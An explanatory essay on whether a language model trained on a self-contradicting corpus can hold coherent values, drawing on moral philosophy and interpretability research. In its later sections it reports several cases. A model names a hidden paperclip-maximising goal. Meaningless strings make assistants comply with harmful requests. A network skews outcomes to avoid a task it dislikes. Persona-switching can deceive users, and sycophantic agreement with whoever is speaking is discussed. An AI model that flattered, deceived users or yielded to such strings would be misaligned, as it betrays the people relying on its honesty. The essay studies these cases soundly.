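# Can a language model hold coherent values when its training corpus contradicts itself?

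## The question, and the argument that the answer is no

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes how probable each possible next word is. The assistants Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini run on such models. Most of what the models can do comes from a corpus, an enormous body of text by millions of people who disagree about dates, God, abortion and whether it is wrong to tell a kind lie. Researchers dispute whether a system that learns from such text can hold one coherent set of values, or only fragments that appear or disappear depending on how a request is worded.

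A value here is a lasting tendency to favour some outcomes or acts over others, and it shows in choices, judgements and reasons. Values are coherent when those choices and judgements fit together across cases, so that an observer who knows some of them can predict others. Coherence matters in practice because nobody can test an assistant on every situation it will meet. Anyone who vouches for its values is extrapolating from a sample, and if the values are not coherent, the sample may be a poor guide to how it will act in other situations.

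Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, put survey questions about values to five leading models of the time, varying only whether the answer options ran up or down and whether the model had to reply with a number or in words. These changes often moved the answers by more than the standard deviation between countries in the human data. Stephen Casper told TechCrunch, in a remark reprinted by MIT News, that models are "imitators deep down". Much stronger models have since replaced those five, so the measurements may be out of date, but Casper's reason still applies because every new model starts out by imitating a corpus full of contradictions.

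### From a corpus to an assistant

Developers build an assistant in two stages, and the first is pretraining. Text enters the network as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, writes the output as p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁), the probability of token xᵢ given all the tokens before it. At each position in the corpus, the training algorithm computes a penalty of −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the token that actually comes next. It then slightly adjusts the network's parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to reduce the penalty.

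Suppose the corpus disagrees about how a sentence should end, so that the same opening continues with "wrong" in a share q of its occurrences and with "fine" in the rest. If a network gives "wrong" the probability p, its average penalty is −q log p − (1−q) log(1−p), which is smallest when p = q. The network therefore minimises its penalty by matching the proportions in the corpus, whichever side is right. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, accordingly treat pretraining as density estimation, the learning of a probability distribution from samples, and they note that the samples inevitably include "errors and half-truths". A perfect match would take a prohibitive amount of data, so real networks only approximate the corpus.

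Pretraining produces a base model. A user gives it a prompt, which is the opening of a text for the model to continue. A program draws one token according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the end, and feeds the longer text back in to draw the next. The context is all the text before the next token, including what the model has already written. The same question can appear in a sermon, a court judgment or a joke forum, and be followed by a different answer in each.

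A model therefore predicts text better if it understands who is writing. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a story in which Linda asks David for a job reference, not knowing that he wants the job himself. To continue the story well, a model has to represent what each of them believes and wants. A persona is a set of traits, beliefs and values that a model can infer from text and write in accordance with.

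The second stage, post-training, turns the base model into an assistant. Developers format text as a dialogue between a user and a character, the Assistant, and adjust the parameters until the Assistant's replies suit them. They may use example replies, pairs in which one reply is better, or rewards. *Are language models rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) describes a common version with rewards, in which people rate outputs, a second model learns from the ratings, and the language model's parameters are then adjusted to favour outputs that the second model scores highly. The Assistant is also a persona, the one people talk to when they use Claude or ChatGPT.

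### How a corpus contradicts itself

Some contradictions are plain mistakes. English Wikipedia is a standard part of training corpora. One passage there dates François de Bourbon-Montpensier's receipt of the duchy of Châtellerault to 1515, while a table elsewhere on the site dates the title to 1492, the year he was born. In *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025) checked 700 random facts from the site and confirmed that other passages contradict 23 of them, about 3.3%. The true rate is probably higher, since their search can miss contradictions.

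Sincere moral disagreement is different, because no archive will settle it. *What Do Americans Consider Immoral?* (Evans and Corichi, 2026) reports that 47% of US adults call abortion morally wrong, 21% call it morally acceptable, and 31% say it is not a moral issue. The last group disagrees with the other two about whether abortion is a moral issue.

Opinions also change over time, and the old texts stay in the corpus. Pew Research Center's *Americans especially likely to view fellow citizens as morally bad* (2026) reports that between 2013 and 2025 the share of adults who call divorce wrong fell from 59% to 30% in Kenya and rose from 53% to 65% in India. Pretraining usually merges texts from all periods into one model, though *TiMoE* (2025) proposes separate networks for separate periods. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* describes talkie, a model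 trained on a corpus that stops at the end of 1930, whose output casts doubt on a second world war. An ordinary corpus can contain both the newspapers of that time and later histories of the war.

Fiction adds views that perhaps nobody holds. HAL 9000, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, kills most of the crew and explains itself calmly. Marks and colleagues worry that a network may learn how an AI behaves from characters like HAL.

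The values expressed in a text depend as much on where it was written as on when. Pew Research Center found that 5% of adults in Germany and 96% in Nigeria call homosexuality morally unacceptable. Websites in the same country and language can differ as sharply. For example, members of a hunting forum will describe a hunt as a good day out, while members of an animal-rights forum will describe it as a killing.

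Some of these contradictions threaten coherence more than others. A careful reader can discount a misprint or a villain's speech, and can attribute an old opinion to its time, without giving up any of their own views. When sincere contemporaries disagree about right and wrong, the reader can't resolve the contradiction so easily.

### Three authors and one lie

A tiny corpus makes the problem exact. A nurse tells a dying man that his son has phoned, which is untrue. Three sentences are in dispute:

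- m: this lie spares someone pain.
- w: this lie is wrong.
- If m then not w: if this lie spares someone pain, then it is not wrong.

Author A thinks the lie is a kindness and that kindness excuses it, so A accepts m, the conditional and not-w. Author B agrees that the lie spares pain but still thinks it is wrong, so B accepts m and w and rejects the conditional. Author C agrees with A that kindness would excuse the lie but thinks the man will see through the story and suffer more, so C rejects m and accepts the conditional and w.

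A set of sentences is consistent if some assignment of true and false to m and w makes them all true. There are four assignments to check, and the conditional is false only when m and w are both true.

| m | w | If m then not w | Whose view |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | false | true | Author A |
| true | true | false | Author B |
| false | true | true | Author C |
| false | false | true | nobody's |

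Each author has a row, so each is consistent. Their pooled statements have none: A and B affirm m and C denies it. Throwing out the denials does not help, because m and the conditional together yield not-w, while B and C affirm w. (Nor does a majority vote on each sentence, since all three sentences have two supporters.)

Suppose each author writes the same number of documents, each stating that author's three opinions in random order, and a network matches the resulting proportions perfectly. Every document it writes will be consistent. For example, once a document has affirmed m, its author can only be A or B, so if the conditional comes next, the network affirms it with probability 1/2. If it does, only A remains possible, and the network affirms w with probability 0. But if the same network is asked the three questions in three fresh contexts, it answers "yes" to each with probability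 2/3, independently of the others. The three answers then contradict one another nearly half the time, with probability 13/27.

Andreas experimented with a closely related corpus, an encyclopedia written by authors with incompatible beliefs. He observes that real web text is similarly incoherent as a whole but mostly coherent within a single document.

### The argument

The case for "no" has four premises.

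1. The corpus contains incompatible values.
2. Training makes the model reproduce the corpus.
3. Whatever reproduces incompatible values has no coherent values of its own.
4. Post-training does not change this.

The first two premises imply that a base model reproduces incompatible values, and the third implies that it therefore has no coherent values of its own. The fourth extends this conclusion to the assistant. The argument is valid, so anyone who answers "yes" has to reject a premise. Hofweber and colleagues state its central claim in terms of beliefs: "Incoherent training data should lead to a model with incoherent beliefs", provided that the model captures the data properly. They present this as a difficulty that they think some post-trained models escape.

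Premise 1 looks safest. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, sampled the main pretraining corpus of Olmo 3, a model with open training data, and classified 3.84% of the documents as left-leaning and 2.17% as right-leaning. Left-leaning documents were more common, but both kinds were present. The premise would be false if the writers disagreed only on the surface and shared the same underlying values. This has some support. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) points out that authors typically write what their readers find morally acceptable, so their text also carries common values. Evans and Corichi chose contested behaviours and left out murder and stealing, so their figures make Americans look more divided than they are across morality as a whole. This agreement makes the problem smaller, but a corpus whose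 writers agree about murder and disagree about abortion still contains incompatible values.

Premise 2 would be false if training favoured one side of a dispute beyond its share of the text. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) reports a modest effect of this kind for facts. Its main corpus gives each problem twice, once with the correct answer and once with a corrupted one, so pure copying would score exactly 50%. A network with 86 million parameters scored 59.0% in favour of the correct answers, and smaller ones did no better than chance. Ceron and colleagues compared the stances of three model families on eight policy issues with the stances in their training documents and found a correlation of 0.88. This may mean that the models reproduce the mix of stances in their corpora, but a model that always reproduced only the majority stance could also produce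 a high correlation, and it would not preserve the disagreement.

Premise 3 is harder to judge, because it is not true of people. A novelist can write a convincing murderer and a convincing saint and still have settled values of her own. The argument for "no" has to show that a language model is more like a library, which can hold the memoirs of both but has no values. Andreas comes close to saying this. If the people who wrote a corpus have incompatible beliefs, he sees no reason to expect the model as a whole to have a belief about any proposition, and he assigns the beliefs to the individual authors whom the model represents in context. The premise would be false if a system could reproduce every side while the network itself, or one persona among many, held a single consistent set of values.

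Premise 4 would be false if post-training left the model with one set of values that governs its replies in every context. Ceron and colleagues found that the political stances they measured are already present in most base models and persist through post-training. Marks and colleagues describe the model as a network that predicts what some character would write, and they say post-training "does not change this overall picture". But their view only partly supports the "no" answer, because they also think that post-training refines one character in particular, the Assistant, with preferences and goals of its own.

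Hofweber and colleagues suggest how something like this could happen for beliefs. If people reward truthful answers, the model's internal states acquire the function of being true, and because the world contains no contradictions, contradictory beliefs become defects. The argument concludes only that such a model ought to be coherent, which is also true of a muddled person. It is also less clear that the reasoning applies to values. A and C could settle their disagreement by finding out whether the lie spared the dying man pain. But A and B already agree on what he felt, so rewarding truthfulness offers no obvious way to settle theirs. Developers who want the Assistant to take one side would have to choose the side themselves.

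## What it means for values to be coherent

The argument that a language model cannot hold coherent values depends on what "coherent" means, and people use the word in at least five ways. It can mean that a model's judgements are logically consistent, that its preferences are transitive, that its answers stay the same when a question is reworded, that its values last over time, or that its stated values match its choices. A model can meet some of these standards without meeting the others.

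### Judgements that can all be true

Judgements are logically consistent if they could all be true together. Each author's opinions about the nurse's lie are consistent in this sense, but the three authors' pooled opinions are not. It is less obvious whether someone's judgements are consistent when she thinks she ought to do two things and can't do both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* gives the example of a defence lawyer whose client lies under oath. The lawyer ought to keep the client's confidence and also to be candid with the court.

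Bernard Williams denied that such a person contradicts herself. His essay *Ethical consistency*, from 1965, compares moral conflicts with conflicts between beliefs and between desires. As Beirlaen (2011), in *Ethical Consistency and the Logic of Ought*, reconstructs the argument, a contradiction follows only from all five of these claims:

1. The lawyer ought to keep the secret.
2. She ought to tell the court.
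3. She cannot do both.
4. Anyone who ought to do each of two things ought to do both.
5. Anyone who ought to do something can do it.

Claims 1, 2 and 4 imply that she ought to do both, while 3 and 5 imply that this is false. Williams gave up claim 4, the agglomeration principle, because people in her position think that they ought to do each thing, not that they ought to do both. Beirlaen objects that this gives up too much. If Smith ought either to fight in the army or to do alternative service, and he ought not to fight, then he ought to do alternative service, but deriving that requires combining the two obligations. Beirlaen proposes to combine obligations only when the person can fulfil both. On either view, the lawyer's beliefs are consistent.

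In "Moral Dilemmas and Consistency" (1980), Ruth Barcan Marcus proposed that rules are consistent "if there is some possible world in which they are all obeyable" whatever happens there. The lawyer could obey both of her rules in a world where clients never lie under oath, so her dilemma does not prove them inconsistent. Williams's example of a man who thinks he ought to avoid all blood sports and also ought to go foxhunting does involve inconsistent principles by this definition.

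A model is therefore not incoherent merely because its answers describe a conflict between honesty and kindness. But Marcus's definition is easy to satisfy and handles permissions poorly. Author A thinks the nurse may tell the lie, and Author B thinks she may not. In a world where nobody tells such lies, nobody disobeys either author, since declining to use a permission breaks no rule, so their views meet the definition. A and B still contradict each other, because an act is permissible only if it is not forbidden. We can use the definition to defend a person with several values against a charge of incoherence, but not to reconcile the views of authors who disagree within a corpus.

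Consistent rules may also give no guidance. McConnell (1988), in *Interpersonal Moral Conflicts*, points out that the lawyer is not helped by a possible world where her problem never arises. He suggests that moral theorists who want to rule out dilemmas are seeking what he calls harmony, rather than consistency. A theory is harmonious if it never requires incompatible acts. An assistant's developers have a similar interest, since they want to know what it will do when two of its values conflict.

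### Preferences that do not run in a circle

A person's preferences are transitive if, whenever they prefer A to B and B to C, they also prefer A to C. Johan Gustafsson's book *Money-Pump Arguments* opens with an academic in 1955 whose preferences are not transitive. He can have a full professorship at $5,000 (A), an associate professorship at $5,500 (B) or an assistant professorship at $6,000 (C). He prefers A to B and B to C, because each time he gets more prestige and only a slightly lower salary. But he prefers C to A, because C pays a lot more.

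Suppose he holds contract A and would pay $20 to act on each of these preferences. The dean charges him $20 to swap A for C, another $20 to swap C for B, and another $20 to swap B for A. He now has the contract he started with and is $60 poorer, and the dean can repeat the trades. This makes him a money pump, and many philosophers conclude that preferences like his are irrational.

The main objection is that if he knows all three offers in advance, he can reason backwards from the last one. He knows that once he holds B, he will pay to return to A. Accepting B would therefore leave him with A and $60 poorer, and he would rather keep C. So he pays $20 for C and refuses the next swap, which leaves him with a contract he prefers to his original one.

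Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, reply with a different series of offers. The dean first offers to let him keep A for $20, with no further trades. If he refuses, the dean offers to swap A for B at no charge, and if he refuses that too, to swap A for C at no charge. The academic again reasons backwards from the last offer, where he would take C rather than keep A. So the second offer is in effect a choice between B and C, and he would take B. That makes the first offer a choice between B and keeping A for $20. Since he prefers A to B even at that price, his foresight leads him to pay $20 for a contract he already has.

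The argument in Gustafsson's book is about the structure of the academic's preferences, which would be just as circular if nobody ever exploited them. The book doesn't claim that anyone is likely to meet such a dean. For a language model, the more practical problem is prediction. An observer who knows all three of the academic's pairwise preferences still can't predict which contract he would choose from all three, because for each one there is another he prefers.

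Researchers can also test transitivity without finding a complete circle of preferences. If a model prefers A to B, and A+ is a better version of A, it should prefer A+ to B. In *Incoherent Values*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested this by writing seven versions of each statement describing an outcome, from least to most worth choosing, and having models choose between every version and the same 30 alternatives. A coherent model should choose the better versions at least as often as the worse ones. This test is harder to pass than one that only fits a utility function, which gives each option a numerical score, to a fixed set of choices.

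### Wording, time and conduct

A model also needs to make the same judgment however a question is worded. It fails if it answers "yes" both when asked whether the nurse's lie was wrong and when asked whether it was acceptable.

Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), in *Incoherent by Design*, tested three small models, with between 7 and 20 billion parameters. They asked each model to judge a scenario from the standpoint of one ethical theory, such as utilitarianism, using three versions of the question. They translated the answers into logical formulas and compared them in pairs. The share of contradictory pairs ranged from almost none to 78%, depending on the theory and the scenario. However, the three versions differed slightly in the moral tension they described as well as in style, so some of the contradictions may be reasonable answers to different questions. Khan and colleagues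 reversed the order of the answer options, which does not change the question, so a changed answer in their test cannot be justified in this way.

A model's values are stable over time if it changes them only when it learns something that bears on them. Suppose a model calls the nurse's lie wrong. It fails this requirement if, an hour later, it agrees that the lie was fine after the user has merely repeated that claim. It can still meet the requirement if it changes its answer because the user mentions that the dying man saw through the story.

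The last kind of coherence is agreement between stated values and choices. A model might rank honesty above kindness whenever it is asked, then write a false job reference because the applicant is desperate. Its statements could be consistent with one another, and so could its choices, while the two follow different rankings. Testing only statements or only choices can't detect this mismatch.

None of the five makes values good. Ajayi and colleagues separate coherent values from reasonable ones, meaning values within the range that a pluralistic society can accept, and they think trust requires both. *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* (Mamou, 2018) quotes a starker version from David Hume, who held that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on one's finger. Someone with that preference could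 be entirely coherent and still be a danger to others.

### When the answer may change with the context

Coherent values do not always produce the same behaviour. The economist Amartya Sen described a guest who chooses one of two desserts and leaves the other for his host. He takes a big apple over an orange, and an orange over a small apple, but when offered both apples he politely takes the small one. He therefore seems to prefer the big apple to the orange, the orange to the small apple, and the small apple to the big one. This inconsistency disappears if manners count as part of the outcome, because taking the big apple and leaving his host the small one is then different from taking it and leaving her the orange.

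The philosopher John Broome imagined Maurice, who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. Maurice can defend these preferences by saying that staying at home is cowardly when the alternative is mountaineering but not when it is Rome, so it counts as two different outcomes. But if every difference in the alternatives may count as a difference in the outcome, no pattern of choices can violate transitivity. Following Broome, Mamou calls this the emptiness problem.

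Broome treats two outcomes as different only if it can be rational to prefer one to the other. The philosopher James Dreier proposed a more permissive test, under which Maurice is rational if he really cares about the difference, and irrational if he never noticed that his preferences were circular or noticed and didn't mind. Mamou finds Dreier's test neither necessary nor sufficient, and thinks decision theory needs a separate account of what is relevant to the person choosing.

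A model might call a hunt a good day out in one context and a killing in another. The single rule "approve of hunting on hunting forums and condemn it on animal-rights forums" fits every answer, but only by listing them. It doesn't predict what the model would say on a third forum, or what it would do if a farmer asked it to help organise a hunt.

A useful criterion has to exclude rules of that sort without forbidding politeness. Variation between contexts is legitimate if a single standard explains it by morally relevant differences between those contexts. Otherwise, the values are fragmented. A feature is morally relevant if it can count as a reason for or against the act. The order of the answer options can't be such a reason, and neither can the mere fact that the questioner would like to hear "yes". The standard has to be based on features that matter wherever they occur, such as who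 gets hurt or what someone promised, so that an observer can apply it to untested contexts.

People will disagree about some features, such as whether local custom can excuse a lie. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) leaves open how far models' moral judgements should depend on context, and describes three positions. A model could refuse to judge dilemmas, apply rules rigidly, or weigh circumstances much as people do. The third position does not specify which circumstances should matter or how much. The criterion does not specify this either and requires only that the same circumstances matter in the same way across contexts.

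This criterion puts some moral content into the idea of coherence. Someone who condemns lies only on Tuesdays follows a single rule, but his judgements are fragmented by this criterion because the day of the week is no reason to condemn anything. Broome's argument suggests that some such restriction is hard to avoid. Immoral values can still meet the criterion. A sadist, for example, responds consistently to suffering, which is morally relevant, by trying to cause it.

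### Four hard cases

Values can be coherent without a single master value. A pluralist who values both honesty and kindness may approve of the nurse's comforting lie but tell another patient a painful truth. Neither value always takes priority. W. D. Ross argued in 1930 that moral principles normally work this way, since keeping an important promise may matter more than preventing a slight harm but less than preventing a grave one. The pluralist's two judgements fit one standard if, for instance, the second patient needs the truth to choose a treatment and the dying man has no such choice left to make.

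An agent may have no preference between two options, even if one of them becomes slightly better. *Money-Pump Arguments* calls this a preferential gap and argues that rational people have none. But the simplest money pump against gaps only permits the agent to lose money, whereas cyclic preferences (A over B, B over C, and C over A) compel the agent to lose it. Gaps therefore look less damaging than cycles, although an observer can't predict what an agent with gaps will choose.

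When one of a pluralist's values is outweighed in one case, it should keep its weight in the next. Marcus went further and held that guilt can be appropriate after a dilemma, according to the PhilArchive abstract of her paper. Fives (2024) objects to a similar view in Williams, arguing that a further step is needed to explain why anyone should regret not acting on a defeated reason. A test of coherence probably doesn't need to include regret. It is enough if a pluralist who approved of one lie because it was kind still objects to a lie that spares nobody any pain.

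A tactful person says "this draft needs more work" to the colleague who wrote it and "it's dreadful" at home. Her opinion of the draft is the same in both places, but she words it more gently to the colleague because she tries not to hurt people needlessly. If she voted at work to publish it and told her family that nobody should ever read it, tact would not be enough to explain the difference.

A flatterer is a harder case for the criterion. He tells Author A that the nurse did right and Author B that she did wrong, and a single rule, "agree with whoever is speaking", predicts everything he says. He is coherent in one respect, because he values approval and pursues it steadily. But an author's opinion has no bearing on whether the nurse did wrong, so his judgements about the lie are fragmented. A model could likewise have a coherent tendency to please its users without having a coherent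 view on anything they ask about.

A system that always picks the first option behaves uniformly, but its choices have nothing to do with what the options say. If an experimenter always listed A before B, B before C and C before A, the system would appear to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Ajayi and colleagues control for order by presenting each pair ten times in each order. The system would then choose every version of a statement exactly half the time, so it would get a perfect score on their main measure, which requires that a better version never be chosen less often than a poorer one. They also test choices between two versions of the same statement, where the system would do no better than chance. Because a system without preferences can get a perfect score on a measure like the first, a test of coherence also has to establish that the content of the options affects the choice.

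### Standards for beliefs, applied to values

Philosophers have already asked what would justify attributing beliefs to a model. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, doubt that a model's behaviour alone can reveal stable beliefs, so they look inside the network. Researchers can train a probe, a small separate model that reads the network's internal activity and guesses whether the network treats a sentence as true. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards that an internal state should meet, each to some degree, before anyone calls it a belief:

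- **Accuracy:** it is mostly right on questions where the model ought to know the answer.
- **Coherence:** it obeys logic or the rules of probability, survives rephrasing, and extends to combinations such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author".
- **Uniformity:** the same method of reading it works for different subjects, such as cities and numbers.
- **Use:** the model relies on it when producing text, so that altering the state changes the output in the expected way.

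They give three reasons for requiring coherence. First, standard theories of rational belief require it. Second, a method that gives different results for "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" is measuring the sentence rather than a belief about the world. Third, coherence lets an interpreter treat the model as having roughly one view of the world. If its apparent beliefs changed with every rephrasing, nobody could say what it believed.

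They also argue that coherence is not enough, because many things other than belief are coherent too. A network might track whether most Westerners believe a sentence, or whether a sentence is both true and easy to verify, and a probe could pick up either of these instead of the network's own belief. The majority view can contradict itself on disputed questions, as it does among the three authors, but it would usually look consistent on settled facts. Herrmann and Levinstein had found earlier that a method based mainly on coherence gave unreliable results when sentences contained negations. Accuracy alone was no more reliable, since probes that scored over 80% on a set of common facts fell to between 40% and 60% once the set included negated sentences.

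The use requirement applies to values almost unchanged. A value is a tendency that shows in choices, so an internal state that never affected any choice would not be a value. Accuracy is harder to apply, because researchers can check where Paris is but have no agreed answer about the nurse's lie. They could use cases on which nearly everyone agrees, such as cruelty for fun, but then a model with coherent but bad values would fail, and the test would be measuring goodness rather than coherence. Uniformity seems optional, since Herrmann and Levinstein require it for practical reasons, and a pluralist's honesty and kindness might well depend on different internal states.

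The standard of coherence for beliefs also applies to values, with one exception. Rephrasing a moral or factual question should not change the answer. The exception is that conflicts between obligations differ from conflicts between beliefs. In *Ethical consistency*, Williams calls conflicts between desires the more pertinent comparison. Someone who believes both that the dying man's son phoned and that he did not must give up one of those beliefs, but the lawyer can continue to recognise both of her obligations throughout her career.

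Coherence is insufficient for values too, for the same reason. Suppose a model gives the same verdict on the nurse's lie in every conversation, however the question is worded, and acts on that verdict. The network might hold that view itself, or it might be very good at predicting what someone like Author B would say and do.

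## Whether the network, a simulated author or the Assistant holds the values

Anyone who asks whether a model's values are coherent has to say what holds them. A verdict on the nurse's lie might belong to the network, to an author whom the network imitates for one document, or to the Assistant. The third premise of the case for "no" is that whatever reproduces incompatible values has no coherent values of its own. That premise could be true of the network but false of the Assistant.

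### An encyclopedia whose authors disagree

Andreas tested a very simple case, an imaginary encyclopedia with three types of author in equal numbers. A-type authors believe one set of propositions, B-type authors believe another, and O-type authors believe everything in both sets, including any contradictions. Each article lists propositions that its one author believes. Nothing in the articles identified their authors. Andreas generated 10,000 articles of ten propositions each and trained an LSTM on them. An LSTM is an older kind of network that reads one token at a time and keeps a running summary of what it has read, called the hidden state.

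When the trained network wrote articles, 31% were consistent with an A-type author, 33% with a B-type author, and 36% only with an O-type author. A linear probe that read the hidden state at the fifth token identified the author's type 98% of the time, which may be close to the best possible accuracy. If the two sets are equally large and do not overlap, and each token is one proposition, an O-type author will draw the first five propositions from a single set one time in 16 and so look like an A-type or B-type author. Since a third of the authors are O-type, even the best possible guesses from five tokens would be wrong for about one article in 48, or 2%.

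Andreas then set the network's initial hidden state to the average of its states on A-type articles. It produced A-type text 89% of the time and O-type text otherwise. The network had therefore learned to represent the author and used that representation when generating text.

As in the example of the nurse's lie, each statement the network writes narrows down who its author could be. A first proposition from the A-type set rules out a B-type author and, on the same assumptions as before, makes an A-type author twice as likely as an O-type one. After five such propositions, the odds of an A-type author over an O-type one are 32 to 1. Separate articles can still contradict each other, because each starts with no earlier statements to narrow down its author. At the rates Andreas found, about a fifth of all pairs of articles would have one A-type author and one B-type author.

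The network wasn't biased towards consistency, either. It reproduced O-type authors, who may contradict themselves, about as often as they occurred in its training data. Andreas concludes that the network as a whole is clearly not an agent with something to communicate, although the right hidden state can make it act like one.

The experiment leaves out several things that might give a network views of its own. The authors in its training corpus list propositions at random and want nothing, so the result bears only indirectly on values. The evidence never favours an A-type proposition over its B-type rival, so the network has no reason to prefer either. The network also gets no post-training. Real models infer authors less reliably, too. In one sample that Andreas quotes from a version of GPT-3, the narrator says they never ate grilled cheese before their mother died, but also that she always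 made it for them.

Andreas also discusses a result on real text that comes closer to values, because a product review expresses approval or disapproval. In 2017, Radford and colleagues trained an LSTM on 82 million Amazon reviews without showing it the star ratings. They found a single neuron that predicted with 92% accuracy whether a review was favourable. When they fixed that neuron at its highest or lowest value, the network wrote positive or negative reviews accordingly, and could write either kind about the same pair of trousers.

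### Simulation and role play

Some writers describe full-size models in much the same way. *Simulators*, a 2022 essay by the pseudonymous writer janus, compares the network to the laws of physics and the characters in its text to the things that obey those laws. On this view, the network can produce characters with opposing goals without sharing the goals of any of them.

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role Play with Large Language Models*, describe a model playing twenty questions. A person would think of an object and stick to it, but the model only gives answers that fit its previous ones, so it may name a different object each time the user regenerates the final answer. Likewise, a model might have no verdict on the nurse's lie until someone asks. But little in the game favours any one object, whereas training might strongly favour one verdict. If a model calls the lie wrong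 in 99 of 100 fresh conversations, then even before anyone asks, it has a tendency to condemn the lie.

Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, offers a different argument for the simulator view. A model's apparent beliefs reverse at once when he steers it to act as a villain, so he thinks they were only predictions of what a helpful assistant would say. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) calls this kind of argument the robustness strategy, because it uses the fragility of humanlike behaviour to undercut a reason for thinking that models have minds. The villain example is weak evidence, since an actor with settled values will also play a villain on request. The model's behaviour when nobody asks it to play a role matters more. Congdon grants that some preferences, such as the Claude models' support for animal welfare, seem to persist throughout a model, though he considers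 them sparse.

The comparison with an actor is also flawed, because an actor has a life apart from the role. *Conversing with a Conversational Agent* (2026) draws on the philosopher Stéphane Chauvier's distinction between subjective simulation, in which someone pretends to do something, and objective simulation, such as a computer model of a storm, which does not require anyone to pretend. The paper classes language models as objective simulations because a model is not an individual who decides to pretend to converse.

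If nobody is pretending, there need not be any values behind the performance, but the performance itself might still involve values. Some simulations actually do what they simulate. A program that simulates a chess player chooses moves, and a simulated author's tendency to condemn lies likewise affects what the model writes. However, values have to last, and an author who exists for one document hardly has lasting tendencies. The Assistant has a better claim to holding values because it appears in many conversations.

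### The Assistant as a character

Marks and colleagues think it may be "fraught" to attribute values to a network but sensible to attribute them to the characters in its stories, including the Assistant. Their persona selection model holds that post-training refines one of the many characters a network has learned. If so, an observer can predict most of what an AI assistant does from that character's traits.

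Some of the evidence comes from training: teaching a model one narrow bad habit can make the Assistant behave like a character who would have that habit. Other evidence comes from odd things that assistants write. Claude Sonnet 4.5, explaining why humans crave sugar, referred to "our ancestors" and "our bodies". A Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer that it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. When researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a remark about not revealing its secret goal, the model wrote that the goal was making paperclips, a common goal in stories about AI takeover. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that post-training rewarded that goal, so the network probably drew it from the corpus.

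Marks and colleagues also cite work on the internal activity of networks. Templeton and colleagues (2024) found patterns that occur when people in ordinary text are sycophantic, secretive or sarcastic. Adding one of these patterns while the Assistant replies makes the Assistant behave the same way. Lu and colleagues found a direction in the network's activity that distinguishes the Assistant from other personas. The same direction exists in the base model, where it seems to represent helpful, professional humans. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence may be lopsided, because patterns left over from pretraining may be easier to interpret than patterns that post-training created.

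The findings are good evidence that the Assistant draws on characters in the corpus, but weaker evidence that its values are coherent, since a character drawn from many sources could inherit their disagreements. A case that Marks and colleagues list as awkward for their theory shows how this might happen. Asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 worked out in its reasoning that the equation was correct, answered that it was incorrect, then apologised and reversed itself. People rarely do this. Marks and colleagues compare the network to an actor with inconsistent stage directions, since it may model the Assistant both as someone who knows arithmetic and as someone who says "no" to simple yes-or-no sums, perhaps suspecting a trick.

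Marks and colleagues attribute other oddities to the storyteller's limits. When an assistant states that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, the network may be unable to write a more competent character. Researchers have also found meaningless strings of text that make assistants comply with harmful requests, and Marks and colleagues compare this to getting the story's author drunk. Each explanation is plausible, but together they let the theory account for a wide range of unhumanlike behaviour after the fact. Under the stage-direction explanation, the Assistant can also have contradictory traits, so even a single character that writes every reply may not be coherent.

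### Preferences outside the Assistant's replies

Marks and colleagues leave open whether the Assistant is the only thing in the system with goals. They tested this with a message, written as if by a user, that gives a model one of two tasks by coin toss. On heads, the model has to calculate the chance of rolling a seven with two dice, and on tails, it has to write a program for poisoning a city's water supply. The message breaks off just before the result, and the network has to continue it.

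Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. The researchers made 50 versions by pairing five tasks the model likes with five it dislikes and varying which task went with heads. The network generally gave the higher probability to the outcome that led to the task it liked. The base model usually gave each outcome a probability of about 50%.

The Assistant was not the one writing in this test, and its preferences don't affect how a coin lands. Post-training had nevertheless shifted the network's predictions toward the outcomes the Assistant prefers. Marks and colleagues offer three explanations. The network itself may have acquired the preferences, which fits the popular picture of the model as a "shoggoth", an alien creature wearing the Assistant as a mask. Or the network may have learned to tell stories in which things go the way the Assistant would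 like. Or the Assistant's traits may have carried over into everything the network writes, while the network has no more goals of its own than a computer's operating system.

Another observation is evidence against the shoggoth view. When researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual chat formatting, it treated the request as part of a data file and continued with the file's technical details. In most cases without that formatting, a post-trained network shows no more sign of coherent goals than a base model does. Marks and colleagues don't think their observations settle the question.

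They also describe an intermediate possibility, in which a simple mechanism selects which persona replies. Suppose a network can imitate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops at 2020. Developers train it to answer questions knowledgeably but to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. The network could learn to imitate an Alice who lies, or it could switch to Bob whenever someone mentions them. If it switches, the system deceives its users even though neither character is dishonest.

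Values could work the same way. An assistant that agrees with both Author A and Author B about the nurse may be imitating a single flatterer, or it may be switching between two sincere characters. Both mechanisms could produce the same replies, so telling them apart would probably require looking inside the network. The assistant's verdicts on the lie are inconsistent either way, but if it is switching, each character may be consistent.

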